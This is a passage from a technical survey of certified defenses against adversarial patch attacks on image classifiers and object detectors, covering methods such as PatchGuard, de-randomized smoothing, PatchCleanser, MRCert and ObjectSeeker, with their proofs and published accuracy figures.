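Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, proposed the first certified defense against patches after breaking two earlier empirical defenses with adaptive attacks. For a patch in a known position, every pixel inside it can have any value from 0 to 1, and every pixel outside has a fixed value. Interval bound propagation carries these ranges through the network, one layer at a time. If a layer computes Wz + b and its inputs lie between l and u, its outputs lie between

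W(u + l)/2 − |W|(u − l)/2 + b  and  W(u + l)/2 + |W|(u − l)/2 + b

For example, suppose a neuron computes 2p − 3q, where p is a pixel outside the patch with the value 0.5 and q is a pixel inside it that can take any value from 0 to 1. The output then lies between −2 and 1. If the next step sets negative values to zero, the range becomes 0 to 1. After the last layer, the method compares the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of every other class. If the correct class's score is higher in every comparison, no patch in that position can change the label.

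The calculated ranges are usually too wide because the method treats each neuron separately. If two neurons copy the same pixel, the difference between them is always 0, but the method calculates a range of −1 to 1. Such errors build up from layer to layer. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained the network to produce narrow ranges, which greatly reduced its accuracy. Their largest network can reach about 89% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, but after training against patches of 5 × 5 pixels, it had 47.8% clean accuracy and 30.3% certified accuracy.

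The method also requires a separate pass through the network for every possible patch position. A 5 × 5 patch has (32 − 5 + 1)² = 784 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image, and a 32 × 32 patch has 37,249 in a 224 × 224 image. This many passes may be tolerable when certifying an image once, but training requires recomputing the ranges after every change to the weights. Training a small network on all positions took 45.8 hours of GPU time, and the team estimated almost 15 days for the largest network.

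Training on only ten random patch positions per image cut the small network's training time to 0.8 hours but lowered its certified accuracy from 22.0% to 18.6%. Shortcuts like this made it possible to train the largest network, but Chiang and colleagues still thought the defense was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

### Small receptive fields and clipped BagNet

Later defenses build the classifier so that a patch can reach only a few of many partial results, and they combine these results by simple arithmetic. The proof then requires only counting the partial results the patch can change and calculating how much those changes can affect the final prediction, rather than following the patch's effect through the whole network.

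Each feature in the last map of an ordinary ResNet-50 has a receptive field of 483 × 483 pixels, more than twice as wide as the image, so a patch can influence most of the features. *PatchGuard* classified ImageNet images from each feature separately and found that a patch covering 3% of the image raised the share of wrong local predictions from 59.9% to 84.4%. With the patch present, the network's overall prediction was wrong for 99.9% of the images.

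BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 that Brendel and Bethge designed to make the network's decisions easier to interpret. It replaces many of the 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which do not mix neighbouring positions. One variant has receptive fields of only 17 × 17 pixels. It turns a 224 × 224 image into a 26 × 26 grid of features, scores each feature for every class, and averages the scores to classify the image.

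Let p be the side of the patch, r the side of the receptive field and s the stride, the distance in pixels between neighbouring receptive fields. Along one direction, a receptive field overlaps the patch only if its first pixel lies in one of p + r − 1 consecutive places. Since receptive fields begin only every s pixels, the number that overlap is at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With p = 32, r = 17 and s = 8, this is 48/8 = 6. The patch can therefore change at most a 6 × 6 window, or 36 of the 676 features.

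Even if a patch can reach only a few features, a single feature with an enormous score can dominate the average. Yu and colleagues' feature norm clipping limits the strength of features but not how many the patch can reach. Clipped BagNet, which Zhanyuan Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, limits both. It passes each score u through tanh(0.05u − 1), which always lies between −1 and 1.

At worst, the patch gives the correct class −1 and a rival +1 at all 36 positions, which shifts the difference between them by 72. If the correct class leads every rival by more than 72 on the other 640 features, no patch at that location can change the prediction. The weakness is that the patch's false evidence remains in the total, so the correct class needs a large lead to outweigh it.

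### Robust masking in PatchGuard

PatchGuard uses the same small receptive fields but removes the most suspicious evidence for each class instead of limiting it. It classifies an image as follows.

1. For each class, it takes the 26 × 26 grid of scores and sets negative scores to zero, so that the patch cannot use them to reduce a class's total.
2. It slides a 6 × 6 window over the grid and finds the position where the scores add up to the most.
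3. It removes the scores in that window.
4. It adds up the remaining scores for each class and returns the class with the highest total.

PatchGuard can mask a window in a different place for each class. By default, it also masks a window in clean images, so it doesn't need to detect whether there is an attack.

Suppose the features outside the patch's window contain 19 units of evidence for "toaster". The mask always covers the window with the most evidence. If the attacker adds 10,000 units inside the patch's window, the mask removes all of them and leaves 19. If the attacker adds so little that the mask covers a different window, the mask still removes at least as much as the attacker added. The total for "toaster" after masking can therefore never exceed 19.

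The attacker can also erase evidence for the correct class. Suppose the clean image has 60 units of evidence for "banana", 5 of them in the patch's window. The attacker can reduce those 5 to zero, and PatchGuard then removes its own window from what is left. If that window holds 12 units, "banana" keeps 60 − 5 − 12 = 43, which is still more than 19.

To certify the image, PatchGuard repeats this comparison for every rival class and all 21 × 21 = 441 window positions. It needs only one pass through the network, because the rest is addition on features it has already computed. This is the main reason the method scales to ImageNet and interval bound propagation does not.

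Masking also removes genuine evidence of the object, but the loss is small if that evidence appears in many places. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, masking each possible 6 × 6 window of BagNet's features in turn changed the answer for only 0.4% of the windows on average. Masking would be more likely to cause an error if the object were recognizable only by one small detail.

Larger receptive fields help BagNet recognize objects but let a patch reach more features. Against patches covering 2% of each ImageNette image, fields of 33 × 33 pixels gave 96.3% clean and 86.0% certified accuracy. Fields of 17 × 17 gave 95.0% and 86.7%, and fields of 9 × 9 gave 91.8% and 82.8%.

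*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021), by Jan Hendrik Metzen and Maksym Yatsura, presents BagCert, which applies majority voting to the features of a modified BagNet. It also presents new conditions for certification and a training procedure designed around them. The threat model can include every rectangle with a given number of pixels, so a certificate for 25 pixels could cover a 1 × 25 line as well as a 5 × 5 square.

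### De-randomized smoothing

A defender can limit the patch's reach by cutting up the image instead of changing the network. In Levine and Feizi's de-randomized smoothing, a base classifier receives one narrow vertical strip of the image at a time, with everything else replaced by a "no data" value. The classifier votes for a class based on each strip, and the class with the most votes becomes the final prediction. A patch can change only the votes from strips that contain part of it.

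The name refers to an earlier defense by the same researchers that kept randomly chosen pixels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it kept 45 of the 784 pixels. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose them, so the defense could only sample them at random, and its guarantee held only with high probability. A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 strips of a given width, one for each starting column, so the classifier can process them all and the guarantee is exact. Classifying every strip instead of a random sample raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.4% to 57.4%.

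Selecting neighbouring pixels also makes the selection less likely to include part of the patch. In an 8 × 8 image with a 3 × 3 patch, four randomly scattered pixels include at least one patch pixel 46% of the time. A 2 × 2 block includes one only 25% of the time, and it gives the classifier a connected piece of the picture.

The proof is short. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses strips 19 pixels wide on 224 × 224 images. Strips that reach the right edge wrap around to the left, so there are 224 strips, one starting at each column. Let the patch be 32 pixels wide, and let n_c(x) be the number of votes for class c.

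1. A strip that starts at column a covers columns a to a + 18, and a patch that starts at column i covers columns i to i + 31. They overlap only if a lies between i − 18 and i + 31. That leaves 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 possible starting columns.
2. The other 174 strips contain the same pixels with and without the patch, so their votes stay the same.
3. The winning class c therefore loses at most 50 votes, and any rival d gains at most 50:

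n_c(x') − n_d(x') ≥ n_c(x) − n_d(x) − 100

4. If c led d by more than 100 votes on the clean image, the right-hand side is above zero, so c still wins.

When each strip casts exactly one vote, a class with 163 of the 224 votes always meets this condition. Levine and Feizi also let the base classifier abstain or vote for several classes at once. The proof still holds because each strip gives a class either one vote or none.

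The proof doesn't depend on how the base classifier works, so a defender can replace the network with a better one and keep the same proof. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) criticizes early certified defenses for being tied to particular models, but that criticism doesn't apply to this one. The network does have to be good at recognizing an object from a narrow strip of the image.

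*Filtered-ViT* (2025) objects that the guarantee relies on assumptions about the patch's size and placement that may not hold in practice. The objection to placement is mistaken for a single patch, because the proof covers every position. It is stronger for several patches, because two patches far apart can change 100 votes, so the winner would need a lead of more than 200 out of 224.

The guarantee also depends on the patch's shape. Because the strips run from top to bottom, a 32-pixel-wide patch touches the same 50 strips whether it is 32 pixels tall or as tall as the image. A patch 100 pixels wide and 10 tall covers slightly less area than the 32-pixel square but touches 118 strips, and no lead is large enough to outweigh that many changed votes.

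### How much these defenses certified in 2020

The table shows clean and certified accuracy (in percent) against patches covering 2% of an ImageNet image and 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image. The figures come from the comparison in *PatchGuard*, except those for interval bound propagation, which Chiang and colleagues reported.

| Defense | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified |
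|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | – | – | 47.8 | 30.3 |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5 | 7.1 | 84.2 | 9.3 |
| De-randomized smoothing | 44.4 | 14.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 54.6 | 26.0 | 83.9 | 47.3 |
| PatchGuard with strips | 43.6 | 15.7 | 84.6 | 57.7 |

On CIFAR-10, de-randomized smoothing had nearly twice the certified accuracy of interval bound propagation and much higher clean accuracy. BagNet did worse than strips on CIFAR-10, which PatchGuard attributes to the images' low resolution. On ImageNet, even the best defense failed to certify about three quarters of the images, and its clean accuracy was more than 20 points below an ordinary ResNet-50's.

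Masking explains only part of PatchGuard's lead over clipped BagNet. PatchGuard also used a BagNet trained to do well on the certification test itself. With conventional training, its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 13.3%, so training accounts for about two thirds of the difference. Zhou and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 62.0% for clipped BagNet, taken from its original paper, which suggests that the PatchGuard comparison used a different version of the network.

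### Counting votes more precisely

The proof for strips assumes the worst case, that all 50 votes the patch can change originally went to the winner. A more precise method checks each patch position separately. It keeps the votes that a patch there cannot affect and gives all the others to the rival. Zhou and colleagues say that clipped BagNet, PatchGuard and BagCert use this type of count.

For example, suppose there are 15 strips and a patch can touch three neighbouring ones. The votes repeat the pattern panda, panda, cat, so "panda" has 10 votes and "cat" has 5. Under the simple count, three votes move from "panda" to "cat", and "panda" loses 7 to 8. But any three neighbouring strips contain two votes for "panda" and one for "cat", so wherever the patch is, it leaves 8 votes for "panda" and 4 for "cat". Even if all three covered strips then vote "cat", "panda" wins 8 to 7, so the image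 is certified. If the patch could cover three "panda" votes at once, the two methods would give the same result.

Adding PatchGuard's masking to this count can raise certified accuracy slightly. Zhou and colleagues tested the combination with a vision transformer as the base classifier, which performs far better on strips than the older ResNet. On ImageNet against 2% patches, masking raised certified accuracy from 41.0% to 43.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 70.3% to 68.9%. The operator must also choose the mask size in advance, and Zhou and colleagues cite criticism that this makes the benefit brittle.

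### Certifying the top k answers

Some applications return several answers, as a shopping app might when it lists the five products that best match a photograph. For these, a top-k certificate guarantees that the correct label remains among the first k, whatever the patch contains.

PatchGuard and clipped BagNet can certify that the correct label stays in the top k by comparing it with each rival separately. They count the rivals that could catch up if the attacker gave them every vote the patch controls. If there are fewer than k, the correct label is certain to stay in the top k. This method overestimates the attacker because it counts the same votes again for each rival. With 1,000 classes and 50 changeable votes, it allows 50 votes for each of the 999 rivals, or 49,950 in all.

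CostCert, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, makes the rivals share the votes. Let v be the number of untouched votes for the correct label at a given patch position, and let v₁, v₂, … be the untouched votes for its rivals, in descending order. To push the correct label out of the top k, the attacker must raise k rivals to at least v, which costs at least

C = Σ max(0, v − vⱼ), for j = 1 to k

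If C is greater than the number of votes the patch can change at every position, the image gets its certificate.

In one of the paper's examples, a patch can change three votes, and the remaining votes are 6 for "panda", 4 for "dog" and 4 for "cat". Comparing "panda" with each rival separately can't guarantee that it stays in the top two, because either rival could reach 7. But raising both rivals to 6 would take four votes, and the attacker has only three. CostCert therefore certifies "panda" for the top two.

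The table gives certified accuracy in percent on ImageNet, against patches covering 2% of the image. All three methods use the same vision transformer.

| Method | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate comparisons | 41.0 | 47.2 | 52.1 |
| Separate comparisons with PatchGuard's masking | 43.5 | 52.5 | 62.2 |
| CostCert | 41.0 | 52.8 | 66.4 |

CostCert has no advantage when k is 1, because the attacker then needs to raise only one rival label and doesn't have to divide votes among several. Its advantage grows with k and with the size of the patch. A patch 96 pixels wide touches 114 of the 224 strips and leaves at most 110 votes for the correct label. Methods that compare the correct label with each rival separately assume that every rival could reach 114 votes, so they cannot certify any image unless k includes all the classes. At this patch size, CostCert certified between 29.9%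 and 57.3% of images, depending on the dataset and on whether k was 5 or 10.

These high figures are for a weaker kind of protection. A top-5 certificate guarantees that the right product stays among the five results a shopper sees, but an attacker may still be able to rank a counterfeit above it. Only the top-1 figure matters for a system that acts on a single label without a person choosing.

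## Certified defenses that mask every possible patch position

PatchGuard and de-randomized smoothing restrict how much of the image the network can use at once, which greatly reduces their clean accuracy on ImageNet. A defender can instead keep an ordinary network and cover parts of the image. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the defense tries masks at positions all over the image. If the masks are large enough, at least one hides the whole patch, so the attacker can't influence the network's prediction on that masked image.

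It is hard to tell which masked image hides the whole patch. The others may still show part of it, and the attacker may control the model's predictions on all of them. PatchCleanser, the 2021 defense by Xiang and colleagues, solves this with a second round of masking.

### A set of masks that covers every patch

Let n be the width of the image, p the width of the patch and k the number of mask positions along each axis. PatchCleanser computes the distance s between neighbouring masks and the width m of each mask as

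s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉  and  m = p + s − 1

For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six mask positions, the stride s is ⌈193/6⌉ = 33 and the mask width m is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The last mask starts at 160 rather than 165 so that it ends at the edge of the image.

A mask that starts at column a covers columns a to a + 63, so it hides any 32-pixel patch that starts between a and a + 32. The first mask hides patches that start at columns 0 to 32, so the second starts at column 33. The last hides patches that start at columns 160 to 192, and 192 is the furthest right a patch can start. Using the same spacing for the rows gives 6 × 6 = 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels. Each covers 8.2% of the image, or four times the area of the patch.

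With three positions per axis, nine masks would be enough, but each would measure 96 × 96 pixels and hide 18.4% of the image. Larger masks make the object harder to recognize. When Xiang and colleagues reduced the number of masks to make the defense faster, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 83.8% to 82.7%, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%.

### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser classifies an image as follows.

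1. It applies each of the 36 masks in turn and classifies the 36 results. If all the answers agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it finds the most common label and lists the masks that gave a different one.
3. For each mask on the list, it keeps that mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks as a second one, and classifies the results. If all 36 answers agree, it returns their label.
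4. If no mask on the list passes this test, it returns the most common label from the first round.

Suppose a patch makes the network label a photograph of a dog as "cat". In the first round, most masks miss the patch and the label is still "cat". One mask covers the whole patch, and the label becomes "dog". Another covers half of it, and the attacker has arranged for the label to become "fox". The defense cannot simply trust the minority label, because "dog" and "fox" are both in the minority.

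PatchCleanser tells the two answers apart by adding a second mask. The mask that gave "dog" already covers the patch, so a second mask only hides a little more of an ordinary photograph, and the answer stays "dog". The mask that gave "fox" leaves part of the patch visible. One of the second masks covers the patch and changes the answer to "dog", so PatchCleanser discards "fox".

### The theorem and its proof

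Let f be the network, x a clean image with the correct label y, and x ⊙ a ⊙ b the image with masks a and b applied. The theorem is:

if f(x ⊙ a ⊙ b) = y for every pair of masks a and b, PatchCleanser returns y for every patched version of x.

The pairs include each mask with itself, which is the same as using one mask. With 36 masks, there are 630 pairs of different masks and 36 pairs of a mask with itself, so certifying an image takes 666 predictions.

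To prove the theorem, let x' be any patched version of x and let c be a mask that covers the patch. The two images differ only under c, so x' ⊙ c = x ⊙ c. PatchCleanser can return a label in three ways.

- **All first-round answers agree.** One of them is f(x' ⊙ c) = f(x ⊙ c) = y, so the agreed label is y.
- **A mask d passes the second round.** One of the second masks is c, and f(x' ⊙ d ⊙ c) = f(x ⊙ d ⊙ c) = y. All 36 answers agree, so they are all y.
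- **No mask passes, and PatchCleanser returns the most common label.** Suppose this label were wrong. Then c would be on the list of disagreeing masks, because its answer is y. With c in place, every second mask also gives y, so c would have passed the second round. This is a contradiction, so the most common label must be y.

The proof places no conditions on the network, so PatchCleanser works with any image classifier.

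### What PatchCleanser certifies

The table gives accuracy in percent for the three networks that Xiang and colleagues tested on ImageNet. Clean accuracy is for the version built against 2% patches, and the last three columns give certified accuracy by patch size. ResMLP uses neither convolution nor attention.

| Network | Clean, no defense | Clean, PatchCleanser | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
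|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 82.3 | 81.6 | 58.4 | 53.0 | 50.0 |
| Vision transformer | 84.8 | 83.9 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| ResMLP | 80.2 | 79.4 | 58.4 | 53.8 | 50.7 |

The ResNet row gives the fairest comparison with PatchGuard, because PatchGuard's BagNet is a modified ResNet. With ResNet, PatchCleanser doubles PatchGuard's certified accuracy of 26.0% against 2% patches. Using the transformer instead adds about nine points.

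The defense lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Certified accuracy is much lower because an image is certified only if all 666 predictions are correct, and a prediction can be wrong when, for example, two masks together hide the whole object.

PatchCleanser's protection declines fairly slowly as patches grow. With the transformer, it certified 46.1% of images against a 64 × 64 patch and 20.5% against a 112 × 112 patch, which covers a quarter of the image. Clipped BagNet and de-randomized smoothing certified no images once the patch was 96 pixels wide.

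The same proof works for other patch shapes if the masks cover them. Xiang and colleagues found six mask shapes that together cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image, from thin lines to squares. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8% against all these rectangles, compared with 68.2% against 1% squares alone. For two patches, the defense applies masks in pairs, so certification requires correct predictions under every set of four masks. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% square.

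### Training on the hardest masks

Certified accuracy depends on how well the network classifies images partly covered by two masks. Xiang and colleagues trained networks to do this by placing two 128 × 128 masks at random on the training images. Saha, Yu and colleagues noticed in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) that networks trained this way still misclassified some images in which a person could easily recognize the object.

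Greedy Cutout trains the network on the masks that raise its loss the most. Trying all 666 mask combinations on every training image would take too long, so the method searches in two steps. It tries the 36 masks one at a time and keeps the worst, then tries each of the other 35 together with it, for a total of 71 predictions. A faster version starts each step with nine large masks and then tries only the four small ones that cover the worst large one, for a total of 26.

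With a vision transformer on ImageNet and 36 masks, this training raised certified accuracy against 3% patches from 58.1% to 62.3%. With nine masks, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 57.7%, almost matching 36 masks without the training. A certificate requires only 45 predictions with nine masks. No training can help when the masks hide the object completely.

PatchCURE, which Xiang and others published in 2024, reduces the computation by using a network whose early layers have small receptive fields and run only once per image. It then applies the two rounds of masking to those layers' features, so only the remaining layers have to run again for each mask.

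### Raising an alarm instead of recovering the label

One round of masking is enough if the defense only needs to raise an alarm. Minority Reports, which McCoyd and colleagues published in 2020, introduced the idea. In its simplest form, the defense raises an alarm whenever the network's label for any masked image differs from its label for the unmasked one. A clean image is certified if the network labels it correctly under every mask. Any patch that causes a wrong label on that image will then trigger the alarm, because the mask that covers the patch still gives the correct label.

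This condition is much easier to meet than being correct under every pair of masks. When Xiang and colleagues gave Minority Reports the same masks as PatchCleanser, it certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against 2% patches. But when tuned to match PatchCleanser's clean accuracy of about 84%, it certified roughly 60%, no more than PatchCleanser, which raises no alarms.

Later methods changed the network or the alarm rule. PatchCensor, first published as PatchVeto, masks parts of the image inside a vision transformer instead of blanking out pixels. It certified 69.4% of ImageNet images, and ViP, which also uses a transformer, certified 74.6%. PatchGuard++ ignores a disagreement unless the network's confidence in the masked answer exceeds a threshold τ. This prevents many false alarms, but it means an image can be certified only if every masked answer is correct and has confidence above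 τ.

CrossCert (2024) runs two different recovery defenses and compares their labels. It certified 64.8% of images, fewer than ViP, and it is slow because it runs both defenses. But for some images it also guarantees the correct label without an alarm, so an attacker can't disable the system on those images by setting off alarms.

### HiCert and the cost of false alarms

One-mask agreement can't certify an image if any mask leads to a wrong prediction. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50 km/h sign that the network classifies as 100 km/h under some masks. An attacker can place a patch in an area covered by one of those masks and make every prediction "100", so there is no disagreement to trigger the alarm.

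Their defense, HiCert, uses the fact that such wrong answers usually have low confidence. It certifies a clean image if every wrong masked answer has a confidence below a threshold τ. It raises an alarm if any masked answer differs from the unmasked one or matches it with a confidence below τ.

Suppose τ is 0.8 and the network classifies the masked sign as "100" with a confidence of 0.6. The mask that covers the patch removes all of the attacker's changes, so the answer under that mask is still "100" at 0.6, and the low confidence sets off the alarm. If the network had instead answered "50" under that mask, the disagreement would have set off the alarm. Every harmful patch therefore causes an alarm.

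HiCert's weakness is that it also raises an alarm on any clean image if the network is uncertain about a masked version of it. The table shows results, in percent, on ImageNet against patches covering 2% of the image. All the methods use the same masks and the same transformer, which has a clean accuracy of 82.5%. False alarms are given as a share of the clean images that the network labels correctly. The last column is the share of all images that are correctly labeled, certified and free of alarms when clean.

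| Method | Certified accuracy | False alarms | Certified without a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 61.4 | 5.6 | 61.4 |
| One-mask agreement | 69.3 | 16.0 | 69.3 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9 | 25.6 | 61.4 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0 | 48.6 | 42.4 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4 | 83.4 | 13.7 |

The certified accuracy of 82.0% is close to the clean accuracy of 82.5%, but at that setting almost half of the correctly labeled clean images raise an alarm. A detector that always raises an alarm certifies every image, and HiCert does this at τ = 1. Certified accuracy for detection therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. One-mask agreement does best in the last column.

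HiCert is still useful where a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm. When Zhou and colleagues attacked ImageNet images with 32-pixel patches, they succeeded on almost all the images that one-mask agreement could not certify. HiCert also catches many of the network's ordinary mistakes. At τ = 0.8, the network was right on 97.5% of the clean images that raised no alarm, compared with 91.3% for one-mask agreement. That could justify the extra work at a checkpoint where guards inspect everything that raises an alarm.

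HiCert also outperformed one-mask agreement on other networks. Against 16-pixel patches at τ = 0.8, it raised certified accuracy from 68.9% to 78.1% with an ordinary vision transformer and from 61.1% to 76.7% with a ResNet.

### Certifying an image that may already carry a patch

An operator doesn't know the correct label, and the incoming image may already contain a patch. The operator would want a certificate that the image gets the same label as the scene would without a patch.

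De-randomized smoothing can certify a prediction without the correct label, but PatchCleanser can't do so for a successfully attacked image. Checking that every pair of masks gives the same answer as the unmasked image works on clean images but fails on these attacked ones. Suppose a patch changes the prediction from "dog" to "cat" on an image that PatchCleanser can certify when clean. The mask that covers the patch restores "dog", which doesn't match "cat", so the check fails. PatchCleanser still returns "dog", but the operator can't tell whether this answer is guaranteed.

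Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that this happens with every successfully attacked version of a certified image. Protecting against two patches instead of one doesn't help if the defense still treats all inputs in the same way. Their defense uses more masks only when the image appears to need them:

1. If every pair of masks gives the same answer as the unmasked image, MRCert returns that answer.
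2. Otherwise, it looks for one mask after which no two further masks change the answer, and returns that answer.
3. Otherwise, it looks for two masks after which no two further masks change the answer, and returns that answer.
4. If it finds none, it returns the network's answer to the unmasked image.

MRCert's condition for issuing a certificate depends on the step at which it stopped. If it stopped at step 1, the answer must stay the same under any three masks. If it stopped at step 2, there must be a mask after which adding any three more leaves the answer unchanged, for four in total. Only the second condition can certify an attacked image.

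To see why it works, suppose A is such a mask and the answer is "dog". The clean original differs from the incoming image only where the patch is, and some mask B covers that area. With A and B in place the two images are identical, so the original also gives "dog", even after any two further masks. Now run MRCert on the original:

- Step 1 can only agree on "dog", because A and B are one of the pairs it checks.
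- Step 2 can only return "dog", because A and B are among the further masks it tries.
- Step 3 can only return "dog" for the same reason, and it can't fail because A and B themselves satisfy its condition.

MRCert therefore gives the clean original the same label as the patched image. The fourth mask is needed because step 3 may use two other masks before adding A and B.

Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with 16 × 16 pixel patches, which cover 0.5% of the image. The attacks fooled the undefended network on 427 images. MRCert correctly labeled and certified about 150 of these (35.1%) as received, while PatchCURE certified none. With 32-pixel patches, every attack fooled the undefended network, and MRCert correctly labeled and certified 24.8% of the images.

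If no combination of up to four masks changes the label of a clean image, MRCert is guaranteed to recover and certify every patched version of it. The "certified after a patch" figures in the table are the percentages of images that meet this condition. VOT is a voting defense in the style of de-randomized smoothing, taken from CrossCert.

| Patch side | Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified after a patch |
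|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | VOT | 71.4 | 50.9 | 30.5 |
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6 | 63.5 | impossible |
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3 | 57.8 | 38.7 |
| 32 pixels | VOT | 71.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4 | 53.4 | impossible |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 |

The 35.1% result from the real attack doesn't conflict with the higher 38.7%, because it covers only images on which the attack had worked, and these are probably harder than average.

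MRCert's extra certificates lower its ordinary certified accuracy. Four masks of 64 × 64 pixels can hide almost a third of the image, so fewer images pass. Against 32-pixel patches, MRCert's ordinary certified accuracy is 14 points below PatchCURE's. In the real attack with patches of that size, MRCert recovered the correct label on 49.0% of images and PatchCURE on 62.2%. PatchCURE is therefore the better choice for an operator who only wants the best label. MRCert makes sense if the system will act differently on certified and uncertified labels, for example by sending the uncertified ones to a person.

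The proof assumes that every incoming image is either clean or a clean image with one patch no larger than expected. If there are two patches, the incoming image differs from the clean original in two places, and a single mask may not cover both. A certificate then guarantees nothing about the original, and the operator can't tell from it that the assumption has failed. Attackers have a reason to exploit this, and DorPatch already spreads its pattern over the image to get around masking defenses. Zhou and colleagues sketch an extension to more patches but leave its proof and testing to future work.

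## Certified defenses for object detection, multi-label classification and segmentation

PatchCleanser certifies the single label that a classifier gives an image. An object detector returns a list of boxes, and a patch can make it miss an object, misplace a box, give a box the wrong class, or report an object that isn't there. If a certificate had to rule out all of these errors at once, probably few images of crowded streets could be certified. The two certified detectors described below guarantee less. Each certificate covers one object, and only against hiding attacks, which make the detector miss the object.

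### What a certified detection is

The usual IoU threshold of 0.5 is too strict for an object that a patch partly covers. If a pedestrian's true box is 180 pixels tall and a patch covers the body, the detector might draw a box around only the top 50 rows of that box, which show the head and shoulders. The IoU is then 50/180, or 28%, so the detection counts as a miss, although a driverless car should brake for it.

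Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, therefore use intersection over area (IoA). If b is the true box, b′ the reported one and |b| the area of b in pixels,

IoA(b, b′) = |b ∩ b′| / |b|

An object is certified at threshold T if the defended detector outputs a box of the right class with IoA(b, b′) > T for all patch contents and all patch locations the threat model allows. The default is T = 0, so any overlap is enough.

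IoA ignores everything outside the true box. A box around the whole picture has an IoA of 1 with the pedestrian, but an IoU below 0.04. A defense could therefore meet the guarantee with enormous boxes, which would let a car detect that a pedestrian is somewhere in view but not locate them. Clean AP partly guards against this, because it still uses IoU and would drop if the defense always drew such boxes.

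Certified recall is the share of true objects that have a certificate. It depends heavily on where the patch may be, so researchers report it separately for far patches, close patches and patches over the object. In the ObjectSeeker tests, a patch is far if it is more than 10% of the image's width and height away from the object, and over the object if at least one patch pixel falls inside the object's box. Small objects limit certified recall for patches over the object. In COCO, 47.2% of objects are smaller than a patch covering 1% of the image, so the patch can hide them completely.

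### DetectorGuard

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) combines an ordinary object detector with a robust classifier similar to clipped BagNet. Such classifiers are too inaccurate to find objects on their own, so DetectorGuard uses one only to check whether the detector has missed an object.

1. The ordinary detector draws its boxes.
2. A BagNet with receptive fields of 33 × 33 pixels turns a 416 × 416 image into a 48 × 48 grid of features. A window of 8 × 8 features slides over the grid, and the classifier decides at each stop whether the window shows an object or background. It sets negative evidence to zero, as PatchGuard does.
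3. DetectorGuard adds up the evidence from all the windows that cover a position and marks the position if the total for any object class exceeds a threshold. It then discards the class, so confusing a bicycle with a motorbike does no harm.
4. Each of the detector's boxes erases the marks inside it. If a dense cluster of marks remains, DetectorGuard raises an alarm. Otherwise it returns the detector's boxes.

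This design tolerates a classifier that often misses objects. If the classifier misses a dog that the detector found, DetectorGuard keeps the box and raises no alarm. False alarms occur mainly when the classifier marks background as an object, and Xiang and Mittal tuned the thresholds to make that rare.

The certificate relies on the small receptive fields. A 32-pixel patch reaches at most ⌈(32 + 33 − 1)/8⌉ = 8 features in each direction, or 64 of the 2,304 in the grid. To hide an object from the classifier, an attacker can at most reduce the evidence at those features to zero. An object is certified if the detector finds it in the clean image and a cluster of marks would remain inside its box for every permitted patch position. For any permitted patch, either the detector then reports a box that covers part of the object or DetectorGuard raises an alarm. The box may have the wrong class,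 so a pedestrian labeled "car" still satisfies the guarantee.

With the detector YOLOv4 on PASCAL VOC, DetectorGuard lowered clean AP only from 92.9 to 92.4 and gave false alarms on 4.0% of clean images. It certified 24.6% of objects against far patches, 18.6% against close patches and 7.5% against patches over the object. When Xiang and Mittal simulated a detector that makes no mistakes on clean images, these figures rose only to 28.6%, 20.7% and 8.3%. The main limit is therefore the robust classifier, which works better on large objects. For example, DetectorGuard certified about 60% of dogs against close patches.

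### ObjectSeeker

ObjectSeeker needs no robust classifier. Like PatchCleanser, it masks parts of the image so that at least one mask hides the whole patch, but its masks don't depend on an assumed patch size. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, evenly spaced. For each line, it blanks out everything on one side and runs an ordinary detector on the rest, then does the same for the other side. This gives 120 partial images in addition to the complete one. Unless a patch crosses all 60 lines, at least one partial image doesn't contain any of it.

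Many of these runs find the same pedestrian, and some find only half of one. ObjectSeeker merges the boxes as follows.

1. It keeps every box from the complete image.
2. It discards a box from a partial image if a box of the same class from the complete image covers more than 60% of it.
3. It groups the remaining boxes that largely overlap and replaces each group with its union.

On a clean image, the second step removes most of the duplicates, so the output is close to the ordinary detector's. When a patch hides the pedestrian in the complete image, no box triggers the second step, so the boxes from the partial images remain.

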